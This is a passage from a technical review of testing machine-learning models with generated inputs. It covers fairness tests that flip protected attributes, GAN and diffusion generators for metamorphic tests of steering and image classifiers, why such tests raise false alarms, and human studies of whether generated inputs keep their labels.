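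That coefficient was negligible, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. An earlier study of politicians' portraits had found by far the most errors for dark-skinned women, and the team's classifiers showed the same pattern on a copy of the portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains the difference, because almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair. If so, the remedy is to train on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

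This explanation is plausible, but the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the regression could not adjust for them because nobody had annotated them. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the edited images would make dark-skinned women easier to classify and could hide the bias being tested for. Even if hair length is the cause, the classifiers still made more errors on the dark-skinned women in the portraits.

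*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Generated faces have no true identity, so human annotators judged whether each pair showed the same person and labeled the faces' attributes. They made 555,000 annotations covering 48,000 pairs of images.

Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combine GANs with diffusion models in *GANDiff-FR*. They generate 200 identities in each of five ethnic groups, then use diffusion to change the pose, lighting or expression. They attribute 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting. The system compares different people across groups without changing any person's ethnic group, so it doesn't test the relation above.

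Reaj and colleagues report a gap between the best- and worst-served groups of 6.3 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for the fairest, but their group-by-group results give gaps of 4.4 and 1.3, so the figures need checking. They also cite a detector that tells their images from real ones with 98.2% accuracy as evidence of realism, but that accuracy seems to suggest the images are easy to recognise as fake.

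### Looking for records near the decision boundary

Changing someone's sex in a table of personal data doesn't require a GAN, because it means editing a single entry. It is harder to find realistic records for which that edit changes the model's output. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to generate these source records, then edits one entry in each to produce the follow-up.

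The idea is that a small change is most likely to alter a decision when the model is almost undecided. The tool looks for such cases in the latent space of CTGAN, a GAN for tables:

1. It generates a million records from random latent vectors and runs the tested model on them.
2. It keeps the vectors whose records received a confident decision and fits a flat boundary, $w \cdot z + b = 0$, between the two outcomes. This is a rough copy of the model's own boundary.
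3. It moves each latent vector straight onto the copy. If $w$ has length 1, the new point is $z_0 = z - (w \cdot z + b)\,w$.
4. Because the copy is rough, it also tries a point on either side, $z_0 + 0.3w$ and $z_0 - 0.3w$.
5. It turns the points into records, changes the protected attribute in each, and saves a record if the decision changes.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$. A vector at $(3, 4)$ is 4 units from the boundary, so it moves that distance to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is on the boundary. The two extra points are 0.3 units to either side, at $(0.78, 1.04)$ and $(0.42, 0.56)$. The method needs only the model's decisions and confidence scores.

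Xiao and colleagues compared the tool with six others on data about income, credit, bank marketing and medical care. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair follow the tested network's gradients and change the entries of a record directly. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm. The table gives averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The tested models were neural networks, and each run was limited to one hour.

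| Tool | Records whose decision changed | Found per second | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Imitator | 149,711 | 50 | 81% |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | 2.3 | 69% |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | 2.3 | 69% |
| ADF | 7,987 | 2.2 | 69% |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 24 | 55% |

Naturalness measures how closely the values in the generated records, and the relationships between those values, match the original data. The gradient-guided tools probably score lower because nothing limits their edits to records that real people could have. Tools that edit entries freely can, for example, produce a record of a loan to a 10-year-old.

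The latent search clearly contributed to the result. On the income data, without the extra points in step 4, the tool found an average of 56,637 records with the fitted boundary and 8,418 with a random one. Its lead over its rivals was smaller on random forests, which have no gradients to follow. It found about 2.5 times as many records as ExpGA on these models, and on the bank data it found only slightly more than an older tool (6,578 versus 6,104).

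A model can have a high count of discriminatory cases even if it is only slightly biased. If changing an applicant's sex moves a loan score by only 0.001, the decision changes for anyone within 0.001 of the threshold, and Latent Imitator is designed to generate records close to the threshold. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that such tests typically report that discriminatory cases exist without measuring whether groups differ significantly.

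The share of original records whose decision changes is more informative. When Xiao and colleagues changed race in the income data, the model's decision changed for 16% of people. Retraining on Latent Imitator's records reduced this to 9%, compared with 13% for NeuronFair's, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.0%.

Another test measures how far the score moves. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) generate realistic records with GANs and similar models, change the protected attribute, and estimate the largest disadvantage a group can expect. For a network trained on the same income data, changing the race in Black people's records raised their scores by 0.03 on average. Over 1,000 decisions, however, the expected worst case was 0.42, compared with 0.14 for white people. A standard method for reducing bias improved an average measure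 of fairness but raised the worst cases to 0.80 and 0.93. A worst case is more sensitive to strange records than an average is, so it depends more on the quality of the generator.

A GAN-based search cannot show that a model is fair. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a constraint solver instead and can sometimes verify that no discriminatory pair exists, but some runs end without an answer.

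### A loan application and its twin

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when its score reaches 0.50. The table shows an application and two possible twins, with invented figures.

| | Application | Plain edit | Adjusted twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | Man | Man |
| Hours worked per week | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Yearly income | $26,000 | $26,000 | $35,000 |
| Score | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

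The plain edit breaks the relation. Only the applicant's sex differs, so the model has used it, and the verdict is bias.

The generator that produced the adjusted twin has learned that men in the data work longer hours and earn more. This changed decision alone doesn't show bias, because a higher income is a legitimate reason to approve a loan. A model that wasn't given sex as an input could make the same two decisions. It would help to run the model on a woman with the adjusted twin's hours and income. If her score were also 0.64, sex would have made no direct difference between those two records.

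The plain edit has the opposite weakness, because a model that doesn't take sex as an input passes every such test, even if it refuses people for working part-time and most of those people are women. Testers can't use a generator to decide whether part-time work is a fair reason for refusal or a stand-in for sex, because that depends on the norm.

### Deciding what else should change

Changing only the sensitive attribute is still common. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the task as finding pairs that differ only in that attribute, while *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that changing it can create unrealistic tests and false alarms. Xiao and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that sensitive attributes are not significantly correlated with the others, and report average correlations of 0.05 to 0.10.

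An average can hide one strong link, though. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measures mutual information, which is zero when one attribute gives no information about another, and treats anything above 0.1 as a strong link. In the income data, sex and family relationship scored 0.27. The relationship entry can be "husband" or "wife", so changing only the sex can produce a record that lists a man as a wife.

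TabChange edits the record directly when the links are weak. When they are strong, an encoder compresses the record, and a discriminator is trained to predict the protected attribute from the compressed version. The encoder is trained to prevent that prediction, and a decoder then rebuilds the record with the new value. The training is adversarial, as in a GAN, but the discriminator detects traces of the old attribute rather than fake data.

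Dahal and Kacker count an edit as successful if it obeys patterns found in the data and no rival method's valid edit is closer to the original. TabChange had the highest success rate in 8 of 11 cases, but in 5 of those it made a plain edit without using its network. When it used the network, it had the highest rate in only 3 of 6 cases. When the edited attribute was sex in one public health-insurance dataset, TabChange succeeded on 1.5% of records, compared with 97.4% for a variational autoencoder.

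More natural records don't solve the problem with the loan either. If women in the data earn less, a natural twin may earn less too, and the test builds the pay gap into its comparison. A tester has to decide which entries to let change with the protected attribute. Changing "husband" to "wife" seems harmless, but a change in income needs a justification. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates dependent attributes along with the protected one when it tests hand-written decision programs, where the dependencies may be easier to state.

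*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) relies less on any single twin. It compares the model's decisions for two groups of records, one similar to the complainant and the other similar to the complainant's counterfactual. The groups may differ in more than the protected attribute, because a different sex or race might have led to a different income or job. The method found more possible discrimination than an older one that required both groups to resemble the complainant, and it did so even when the model satisfied a standard definition of counterfactual fairness. In the loan example, it could therefore report discrimination against the woman because men in comparable positions earn more and get approved, a result that the plain edit is designed to exclude.

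## What must be true for a broken relation to reveal a fault?

With the loan application, the same changed decision could count as bias or not, depending on what else the generator had edited. Tests with generated images have the same weakness. Take the earlier steering example again, with 3 degrees left on the sunny frame and 16 on the snowy version. The tester can blame the model only if four assumptions hold:

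1. *The relation is true of the task.* If a careful driver would also steer differently in snow, the model may be right both times.
2. *The generator changed only what it was meant to change.* If it sharpened the bend while adding snow, 16 degrees may be the right angle for the new road.
3. *The follow-up input lies within the model's intended use.* If the maker offers the system only for dry roads, the test has found a limit that the maker already declared.
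4. *The tolerance is right.* If safe drivers differ by 15 degrees on that bend, both outputs may be acceptable.

When any of these fails, a broken relation can be a false alarm.

### Relations that fail for some inputs

The sine relations are theorems, so a program that breaks one is always faulty. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) makes a similar case for optimisation problems, where many relations can be proved from established theory. It notes that testers in most other fields guess their relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them, so the relations themselves may be wrong.

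Even a relation that sounds trivial may not hold for unusual inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of software that reads YAML, a common format for settings files. The relation was that extra spaces at the end of a file should make no difference. But in some YAML text blocks the spaces become part of the text, so the test raised false alarms. The team gave ChatGPT the cause and an example and asked it to repair the test. The repaired test handled inputs like the example but still raised false alarms on others.

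*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) assumes that a relation doesn't apply to a program if every test breaks it. For example, adding the same constant to both inputs leaves the result of a subtraction unchanged, but not the result of an addition, so this rule correctly drops the relation for addition. The rule would be risky for a learned model, though. A model that failed on every snowy image would break a true relation in every test, so the tester would discard the relation and miss the fault.

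Xie and colleagues distinguish required relations from merely expected ones. In *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, Seca (2021) explains that breaking a required relation reveals a fault, while breaking an expected one shows that the program's behavior differs from what the user expected. Most relations for GAN-generated images are merely expected, so a person still has to decide whether the model or the expectation is wrong.

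### Should a car steer the same way in snow?

The argument for DeepRoad's weather relation is mostly geometric. How far the wheels must turn depends largely on the sharpness of the bend and the length of the car, and snow changes neither. But a driver on snow may take the bend more slowly, correct a slide, or follow the tracks of earlier cars because the lane markings are hidden. These adjustments seem unlikely to change the steering wheel's angle by 40 degrees on a gentle highway bend, but they could explain some differences of around 10 degrees, so in this respect DeepRoad's counts at the wider bounds are better evidence of faults.

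While arguing for a different part of DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may fail on a snow-covered road because the lane markings that guide it have disappeared. This raises another difficulty, because the tester would then be expecting the same answer from less information. That can be reasonable, since a person can often still find the road from its edges and the trees beside it. In heavy enough snow, however, no steering angle is safe and the car should slow down or stop. DeepRoad checks only the steering, so it can't give a model credit for slowing down or stopping.

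A team can avoid the question of how darkness should affect driving by comparing synthetic images with real ones taken in the same conditions. The team could record a route by day and again at night, use a GAN to translate the daytime frames into night, and run the model on the synthetic and real night frames from the same places. The model should steer similarly on both sets because both show the road in the dark.

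If the model's error differed between the real and synthetic night frames, the cause would usually be the generator rather than the model, though the car might also have taken a slightly different line on the second drive. Suppose the average error is 3 degrees by day, 5 on real night frames and 9 on synthetic ones. A tester without the real frames would attribute an increase of 6 degrees to darkness, when real darkness adds only 2. The method needs real night footage, which the generator was supposed to replace, but a short drive might be enough to check a generator before using it to make thousands of other images.

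### How close is close enough?

If the tolerance is too tight, a broken relation may mean only that the model output a different but safe steering angle. A tolerance that is too loose misses real faults. For example, a model that steered 8 degrees too far right in every snowy frame would pass with a tolerance of 10 degrees, even though the car could leave the road.

Written answers are even harder to compare than angles. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4 and two open models, all released by 2024. A separate language model scored how similar two answers were in meaning, and the team had to decide which scores counted as a broken relation. To reduce false alarms, they checked some early results by hand and chose cut-offs that kept only 75% of the genuine failures.

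Cho and colleagues examined 937 broken relations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms. They report a similar rate for older language software, so most of the false alarms seem to come from the method rather than from anything specific to large language models. The 60% figure covers only relations about text, so it is weak evidence about GAN-generated images, but it shows that the number of broken relations can be much higher than the number of faults.

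### Why GAN training can change the right answer

Because the discriminator compares translated images with real snowy photographs, training pushes the translated images, taken together, to resemble the snowy collection, including in how often things appear. Suppose other cars appear in 60% of the sunny frames and 20% of the snowy ones. A generator that matched the snowy collection perfectly would have to remove the cars from at least 40% of all frames. In general, if a feature appears in a share $p$ of the source images and a share $q$ of the target images, a perfect match changes that feature in at least

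$$|p - q|$$

of the images. Equal shares don't guarantee safety either, because the generator could remove a car from one frame and add one to another.

Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated the effect with brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained CycleGANs to translate between two kinds of MRI scan, Flair and T1, which show the same brain differently. Half of the Flair scans contained tumours. They varied the share of tumours in the T1 training scans from 0% to 100%, in 11 steps, and translated the same 300 unseen scans each time.

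The more tumours the T1 training scans contained, the more appeared in CycleGAN's translations, although a faithful translation would have kept every tumour and added none, whatever the training mix. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' images when none of those training scans contained them, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of them did. The counts came from a classifier with only 80% accuracy, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the change is also visible in the example scans.

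Training on matched pairs of scans helped only partly. The classifier's predictions were steadier, but the size of the translation errors still varied with the mix. The mix had the least effect on a network trained to minimise pixel differences from the correct scan, without a discriminator, but that network failed on tumours if its training data contained none. This approach is hard to use for driving because it needs photographs of the same road scene with and without snow.

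Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated scans for diagnosis but don't discourage using them as extra training data. A metamorphic test is closer to diagnosis because the tester draws a conclusion from each image. A few altered images may do little harm among thousands of training examples, but each one can cause a false alarm in a test.

Translated road images can lose content too. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *GAN-Based Day-to-Night Image Style Transfer for Nighttime Vehicle Detection* that GANs tend to lose objects when the change is large, such as from day to night, and they designed a GAN to preserve them. DeepRoad's snowy images all came from one video, so if it showed little traffic, UNIT's training would have rewarded removing cars. A missing car may not matter for steering, but it would invalidate a test of braking.

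Cycle consistency is meant to prevent such losses, but the information needed to restore a car doesn't have to stay visible. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the translation back to a photograph restored the dots precisely.

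CycleGAN had encoded the details in the map as brightness variations too faint for a person to notice. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as far stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

Hiding the dots does no harm on a map, which shouldn't show them anyway. On a road image, a generator could likewise paint over a lane marking but hide a trace of it in the snow, which the reverse generator could use to restore the marking. A low cycle-consistency loss therefore doesn't show that a person can still see the road.

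DeepRoad uses the intermediate image as its follow-up input, so the steering model would receive any hidden signal along with the snow. Chu and colleagues compare the signal to an adversarial attack on the generator that translates the image back. They did not test whether it disturbs other networks. They also studied CycleGAN rather than UNIT, although the two train with similar losses. A tester could check for this problem by saving the snowy images as JPEGs and running the steering model again. If many failures disappeared, the snow probably did not cause them.

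Some newer tests reduce the risk by restricting the generator's changes. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* sets its diffusion model to a transformation strength of 0.2. A low strength keeps the result close to the original, but presumably also limits how much snow the model can add. Other testers use diffusion models to replace only things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the background. Attaoui and Pastore object that this leaves much of the models' ability unused. That's true, but the restriction also lets the tester keep the original answer.

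### How many of the alarms are false?

Even if the generator rarely changes the correct answer, false alarms can outnumber real faults. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tests, a model gets every source image right, and the generator changes the correct answer in 50 tests. The model gives the new correct answer in all 50, so it breaks the relation each time without making a mistake. It errs on 2% of the other 950, which adds 19 real faults. The tester sees 69 broken relations, and 50 of them (72%) are false alarms.

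If the generator alters the answer in a share $a$ of the tests and the model errs on a share $e$ of the rest, the share of false alarms is

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)e}.$$

The next table keeps the generator the same and changes only the model.

| Model's error rate on unaltered tests | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
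| 0.2% | about 2 | 50 | 96% |

A better model has fewer faults, so with the same generator, a larger share of the alarms are false. At least half of the alarms will be real only if the generator changes the correct answer no more often than the model gets it wrong. A generator that was reliable enough to test the steering models of 2018 may therefore be too unreliable to test a much better model.

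The same arithmetic affects surveys in which people check generated images. In the example, people who checked only the tests that the model failed would find an altered answer in 72% of them, although the generator altered the answer in only 5% of all the images. Both figures are correct, but the 72% depends on the model as well as the generator.

### Faults that leave the relation intact

Now suppose that in 10 of the 50 altered tests, the model keeps its answer for the original image, which is now wrong. These extra errors make the test results look better, because the relation holds in those 10 tests. The number of alarms falls from 69 to 59, and the share that are real rises from 28% to 32%.

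Two outputs can also be wrong in the same way even when the generator works perfectly. If a model mistakes a crash barrier for the edge of its lane in both sunshine and snow, it may steer 12 degrees too far left each time and still pass the test, because the outputs agree.

Labels can catch some of these errors. Cho and colleagues found that checking answers against labels revealed more faults than checking relations did, though the relations also caught some failures that the labels missed. The two methods are worth combining when labels already exist. Tian and colleagues did this for steering by comparing the output on the transformed image with the human driver's angle. That comparison can catch the error if the outputs on the original and transformed images are both 12 degrees off.

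### Better models fail on stranger inputs

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with DeepJanus, a tool that Attaoui and colleagues later compared with DESIGNATE. In this experiment, DeepJanus changed digits by moving the points that define their curves, and roads in much the same way, without using a GAN.

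For each of two versions of a digit classifier, one with 99.1% accuracy and the other with 84.3%, people looked at 90 misclassified images and said which digit they saw. They failed to name the original digit in 21 of the images that the more accurate version misclassified, compared with 8 for the less accurate one. The participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so these counts combine unrecognisable images with clear images of a different digit. Only one person judged each image, but the difference was statistically significant.

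The second experiment used two versions of a steering model in a driving simulator. Riccio and Tonella trained the better version on 30 varied roads and the worse one on a single wavy road. They counted a failure as invalid if the road had a bend tighter than American design guidelines allow at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

| Tested model | Failures checked | Invalid failures | Share invalid |
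|---|---|---|---|
| Better digit classifier | 90 | 21 | 23% |
| Worse digit classifier | 90 | 8 | 9% |
| Better steering model | 142 | 141 | 99% |
| Worse steering model | 229 | 173 | 76% |

The better steering model failed on only one road that met the guidelines, and that road met them by less than five inches. Riccio and Tonella see this as a good sign for the model, since it failed almost only on roads that engineers shouldn't build. Their explanation, which differs from the arithmetic above, is that DeepJanus keeps changing an input until the model fails, so a better model requires larger and stranger changes. GAN-based tools that search for failures probably have the same tendency, but this experiment did not test them.

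### DeepRoad's own input filter

The sharp bends were recognisable as roads, but they were "invalid" because they fell outside the model's intended use. That use is often hard to define for a learned model. Ordinary programs can reject unsuitable inputs, as a square-root function does with a negative number. But *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* gives the example of an animal classifier, which will name an animal even when given a picture of a car.

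Zhang and colleagues gave DeepRoad a filter to deal with this problem. It is meant to run in the car, refuse images that look too different from the training data, and advise the driver to take over. It has four steps:

1. VGG-19, the network that CAGFuzz also uses to compare images, turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its content and texture.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces the lists for the new images and a sample of training images to three numbers each.
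3. The filter averages the distances from each new image to the 100 nearest training images.
4. It refuses the image if that average exceeds a threshold.

The team tested the filter on 600 real images of each kind of weather. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

Those figures probably overstate how well the filter works. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube, but the sunny ones came from Udacity, like the training data. The filter may therefore have been responding partly to differences between the sources as well as the weather, and testing it on sunny YouTube footage would have helped to check this. The team also gave 2.5 as an example threshold after plotting the distances for these same images, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Few drivers would accept a system that refused a fifth of sunny frames.

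Zhang and colleagues call the refused images invalid, meaning unlike the training data. A snowy road is valid in the ordinary sense, because a person can recognise it and decide how to steer. But the filter is based on the theory that a model can be expected to be accurate only on data like its training data, and all 33,805 of Udacity's training frames were sunny. By that standard, a steering model trained on those frames is not expected to work in snow.

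Whether such a failure matters depends on the whole system. If the car has no filter, or its maker says it can drive in winter, steering off a snowy road is a fault whatever the training data contained. If a filter rejects the image and the driver takes over in time, the steering error has no effect, so the tester should check the handover instead. The most worrying failures are on snowy images that the filter accepts. In the experiment, it accepted 15% of the real snowy images, or about 90 of the 600.

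Zhang and colleagues ran the filter only on real images, so it's unclear how many of DeepRoad's thousands of inconsistencies it would have prevented. Running it on the synthetic images would help answer this. If it rejected nearly all of them, the inconsistencies would mainly show why a model trained on sunny images needs a filter. If it accepted the synthetic snow but rejected the real snow, either the synthetic images were not very snowy or the filter was distinguishing Udacity's camera from others rather than detecting snow.

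## Do people agree that the generated inputs keep their label?

A filter like DeepRoad's can reject an image that looks unlike the training data, but it can't determine whether an image generated as a 5 still shows a 5. The most direct way to find out is to ask people what the images show. In most of these studies, people could recognise something in a GAN-generated image, but it often wasn't what the tester had assumed.

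### 220 people check the failures of five tools

In 2022, Riccio and Tonella published the first broad comparison, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five tools, including their own DeepJanus, against classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every tool started from a single class, the digit 5 for the first two datasets and pizza for ImageNet. Each tool supplied 100 misclassified images, or 20 for ImageNet.

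Two of the 220 crowd workers classified each image. For digits and house numbers, they could choose any of the ten digits or reply that the image didn't show one. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another object and no object. An image counted as valid if both workers recognised something that belonged to the task. A valid image kept its label if both still saw a 5, or a pizza for ImageNet.

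Each cell in the table shows the share of images that were valid, then the share of those valid images that kept their label. "Feature perturbations" is the method by Dunn and colleagues, which changes the layers of a GAN. SINVAD, which searches latent vectors, used an autoencoder for digits and house numbers, and BigGAN for ImageNet.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
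|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature perturbations | Layers of a GAN | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DeepJanus | Curves that form the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

The two figures can be far apart because an image can be valid without keeping its label. One of SINVAD's house numbers started as a 5, but the workers read the result as a 1. The image is valid because it still looks like a house number, but a classifier that answers "1" is right. Searching a generator can easily turn one digit into another, whereas DLFuzz only adds faint noise, which leaves the original digit visible.

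The percentages leave out images on which the two workers disagreed about validity, which made up between 24% and 32% of each tool's house numbers. Of all 100 house numbers from feature perturbations, the workers agreed on the validity of 75, called 61 of those valid and still saw a 5 in 28, so they confirmed 28 of the 100 reported failures. They confirmed 50 of 100 for the method's handwritten digits and only 6 of 100 for SINVAD's house numbers.

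Workers still read only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images as a 5, which is odd because its changes should be hard to notice. The original photographs have a low resolution and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so the workers may have misread images that DLFuzz had hardly changed. If so, the GAN's 46% isn't much worse than the photographs allow. DeepXplore's 79% counts against this explanation, because its changes are cruder and should have made the digits harder to read. The study doesn't report how the same workers labelled the unaltered photographs, which would have helped test the explanation.

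The perfect score on ImageNet is based on 20 pictures of pizza. A method that kept the label only 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about once in 20 attempts. Still, workers confirmed all 20 failures from feature perturbations and only 5 of SINVAD's 20, even though both tools used BigGAN and tested the same classifier. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does worse because, unlike feature perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

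### What automatic validators miss

Paying two people to look at every image is expensive, so testers would like software to do it. Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, SelfOracle and DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). Both train a variational autoencoder on the tested classifier's training images. The autoencoder reconstructs images similar to those better than unfamiliar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is invalid.

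The validators differ in how they decide what counts as poor:

- *SelfOracle* measures the error $e$ between an image and its copy, and fits a statistical curve to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses how many ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject. The study allowed 0.01%, which puts the threshold $\theta$ where $P(e > \theta) = 0.0001$.
- *DAIV* has its autoencoder give a range of likely values for each pixel, and scores how well the image fits. It also needs a second collection of images that don't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothes when the task is reading digits. It uses the threshold that best separates the two collections.

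Averaged over both validators and all three tasks, the validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. Because most of the images were valid, a validator that accepted every image would have done better, matching people 88% of the time when averaged the same way.

The results for GAN-generated images are worse than the average. Workers judged 19 of these images invalid, 15 from feature perturbations and 4 from SINVAD with BigGAN, and both validators accepted all 19. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image from every tool. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of ImageNet, from which the autoencoders had learned so many small features that they could rebuild almost anything, including a patchwork of objects that made no sense to a person.

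The validators also rejected many images that people could read. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid handwritten digits from DeepXplore, apparently because their backgrounds were grey instead of completely black like those in the training data.

Even a much better validator of this kind couldn't detect a changed label, because it receives the image but not its intended label. If a GAN turns a 5 into a clear 3, the autoencoder will rebuild it well, since the training data contains many 3s.

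Newer work relies more on human judgment. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a validator on labels from people. It uses active learning, in which the program picks the images people should label next, so they don't have to look at every one. The validator averaged 97% accuracy and outperformed two earlier ones. Like the 78% above, this figure is easier to interpret alongside the share of images that were valid to begin with.

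*XMutant* (2025) presents a fuzzing tool and checks the generated images with SelfOracle. It also has people report which digit they see, which covers both validity and the label. For altered film reviews, it prompts ChatGPT to answer "positive", "negative" or "invalid", and repeats the question five times because the answers vary. Unlike an autoencoder, this check can detect that a positive review has become negative.

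### The same search with three kinds of generator

The tools in the 2022 study differ in too many ways to show whether a GAN is a good choice of generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model using the same search procedure.

The search starts from the latent vector of an image that the classifier gets right, and makes 25 altered copies. In each round it keeps the 10 copies that come closest to causing an error, recombines them, and adds noise to the results:

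$$z' = z + \delta \, \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers and $\delta$ sets the size of the step. The search doubles $\delta$ after a round with no improvement, and stops at the first wrong answer or after 250 rounds. It keeps each number in the latent vector within the range observed for that generator. The team ran everything twice, once with a small initial step and once with a step ten times larger.

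The five tasks covered handwritten digits, house numbers, small CIFAR-10 photographs, ImageNet teddy bears and ImageNet pizzas. Each generator made 100 starting images for each task, and the search used those that the classifier recognised. Afterwards, 364 people judged the failures, two per image.

The table counts a failure as usable if both people found the image valid and it still showed the original class. "42 of 96" means the classifier failed on 96 images and 42 of those failures were usable.

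| Task | Initial step | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 44 |
| Handwritten digits | Large | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | Small | 7 of 33 | 5 of 36 | 15 of 66 |
| House numbers | Large | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 5 of 32 | 4 of 46 | 29 of 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
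| Teddy bears | Small | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 |
| Teddy bears | Large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | Small | 21 of 25 | 36 of 87 | 65 of 71 |
| Pizzas | Large | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The GAN did best on handwritten digits, where it produced 42 usable failures with the large step, compared with 12 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model was originally trained on colour pictures, which may have made it less suited to small grey digits. On house numbers, the GAN led with the large step, but the diffusion model also reached 15 usable failures with the small step.

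The diffusion model did far better on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10 with the large step, it produced 37 usable failures, about seven times the GAN's 5. The paper's text puts the advantage at up to 32 times, which doesn't match its results. The autoencoder's pictures of teddy bears and pizzas were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 and 25 of its 100 starting images, though a good share of the failures the autoencoder found were usable.

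Across all ten rows, people confirmed 202 of the GAN's 694 failures (29%) and 316 of the diffusion model's 774 (41%). The totals would be different for other tasks, but a tester who used either generator without checking its images would probably have reported more false alarms than faults.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made the images less valid or less likely to keep their label. This is roughly true of the GAN, but not of the diffusion model's house numbers. There, the larger step led to 29 more failures but cut the usable ones from 15 to 4.

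The comparison also favours the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it had learned from a huge collection of pictures before the team adapted it to each task. For ImageNet, they adapted it separately to teddy bears and pizzas. The GAN for CIFAR-10 was a fairly simple design that learned only from CIFAR-10. The results are a good guide to what a tester could expect from these particular generators, but weaker evidence about whether GANs in general are worse at keeping labels.

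The pizza images also show that the search method affects whether inputs keep their label. Like the 2022 study, this one used BigGAN for ImageNet. Feature perturbations kept the label in all 20 pizza images in the 2022 study, whereas searching BigGAN's latent vectors kept it in only about half of the valid ones here. This search limited the range of the vectors, which was evidently not enough to preserve the label. Changing the generator's layers may be safer, but 20 images are too few to establish that.

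### What the better images cost

GANs are much faster than diffusion models. In the experiments by Maryam and colleagues, generating one handwritten digit took 0.7 milliseconds with the GAN and about 960 with the diffusion model. For an ImageNet picture, the times were 21 milliseconds and 1.9 seconds.

The diffusion model made up for some of its slowness by needing fewer rounds. With the large step, a search for a failing pizza took 48 rounds on average with the GAN and 13 with the diffusion model. At 25 images per round, image generation took roughly 25 seconds with the GAN and 10 minutes with the diffusion model. But only 44% of the GAN's failing pizzas were usable, compared with 86% of the diffusion model's, so a team that pays people to check every failure could easily prefer the diffusion model.

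Training time depends on whether a trained model is already available. For handwritten digits, training the GAN took 9 minutes and adapting the diffusion model took almost 7 hours. For ImageNet, the paper lists 15 days for BigGAN and 30 minutes for adapting Stable Diffusion, but the 30 minutes exclude the huge amount of computation someone else had already used to train Stable Diffusion.

### Can a better GAN or a gentler search keep the label?

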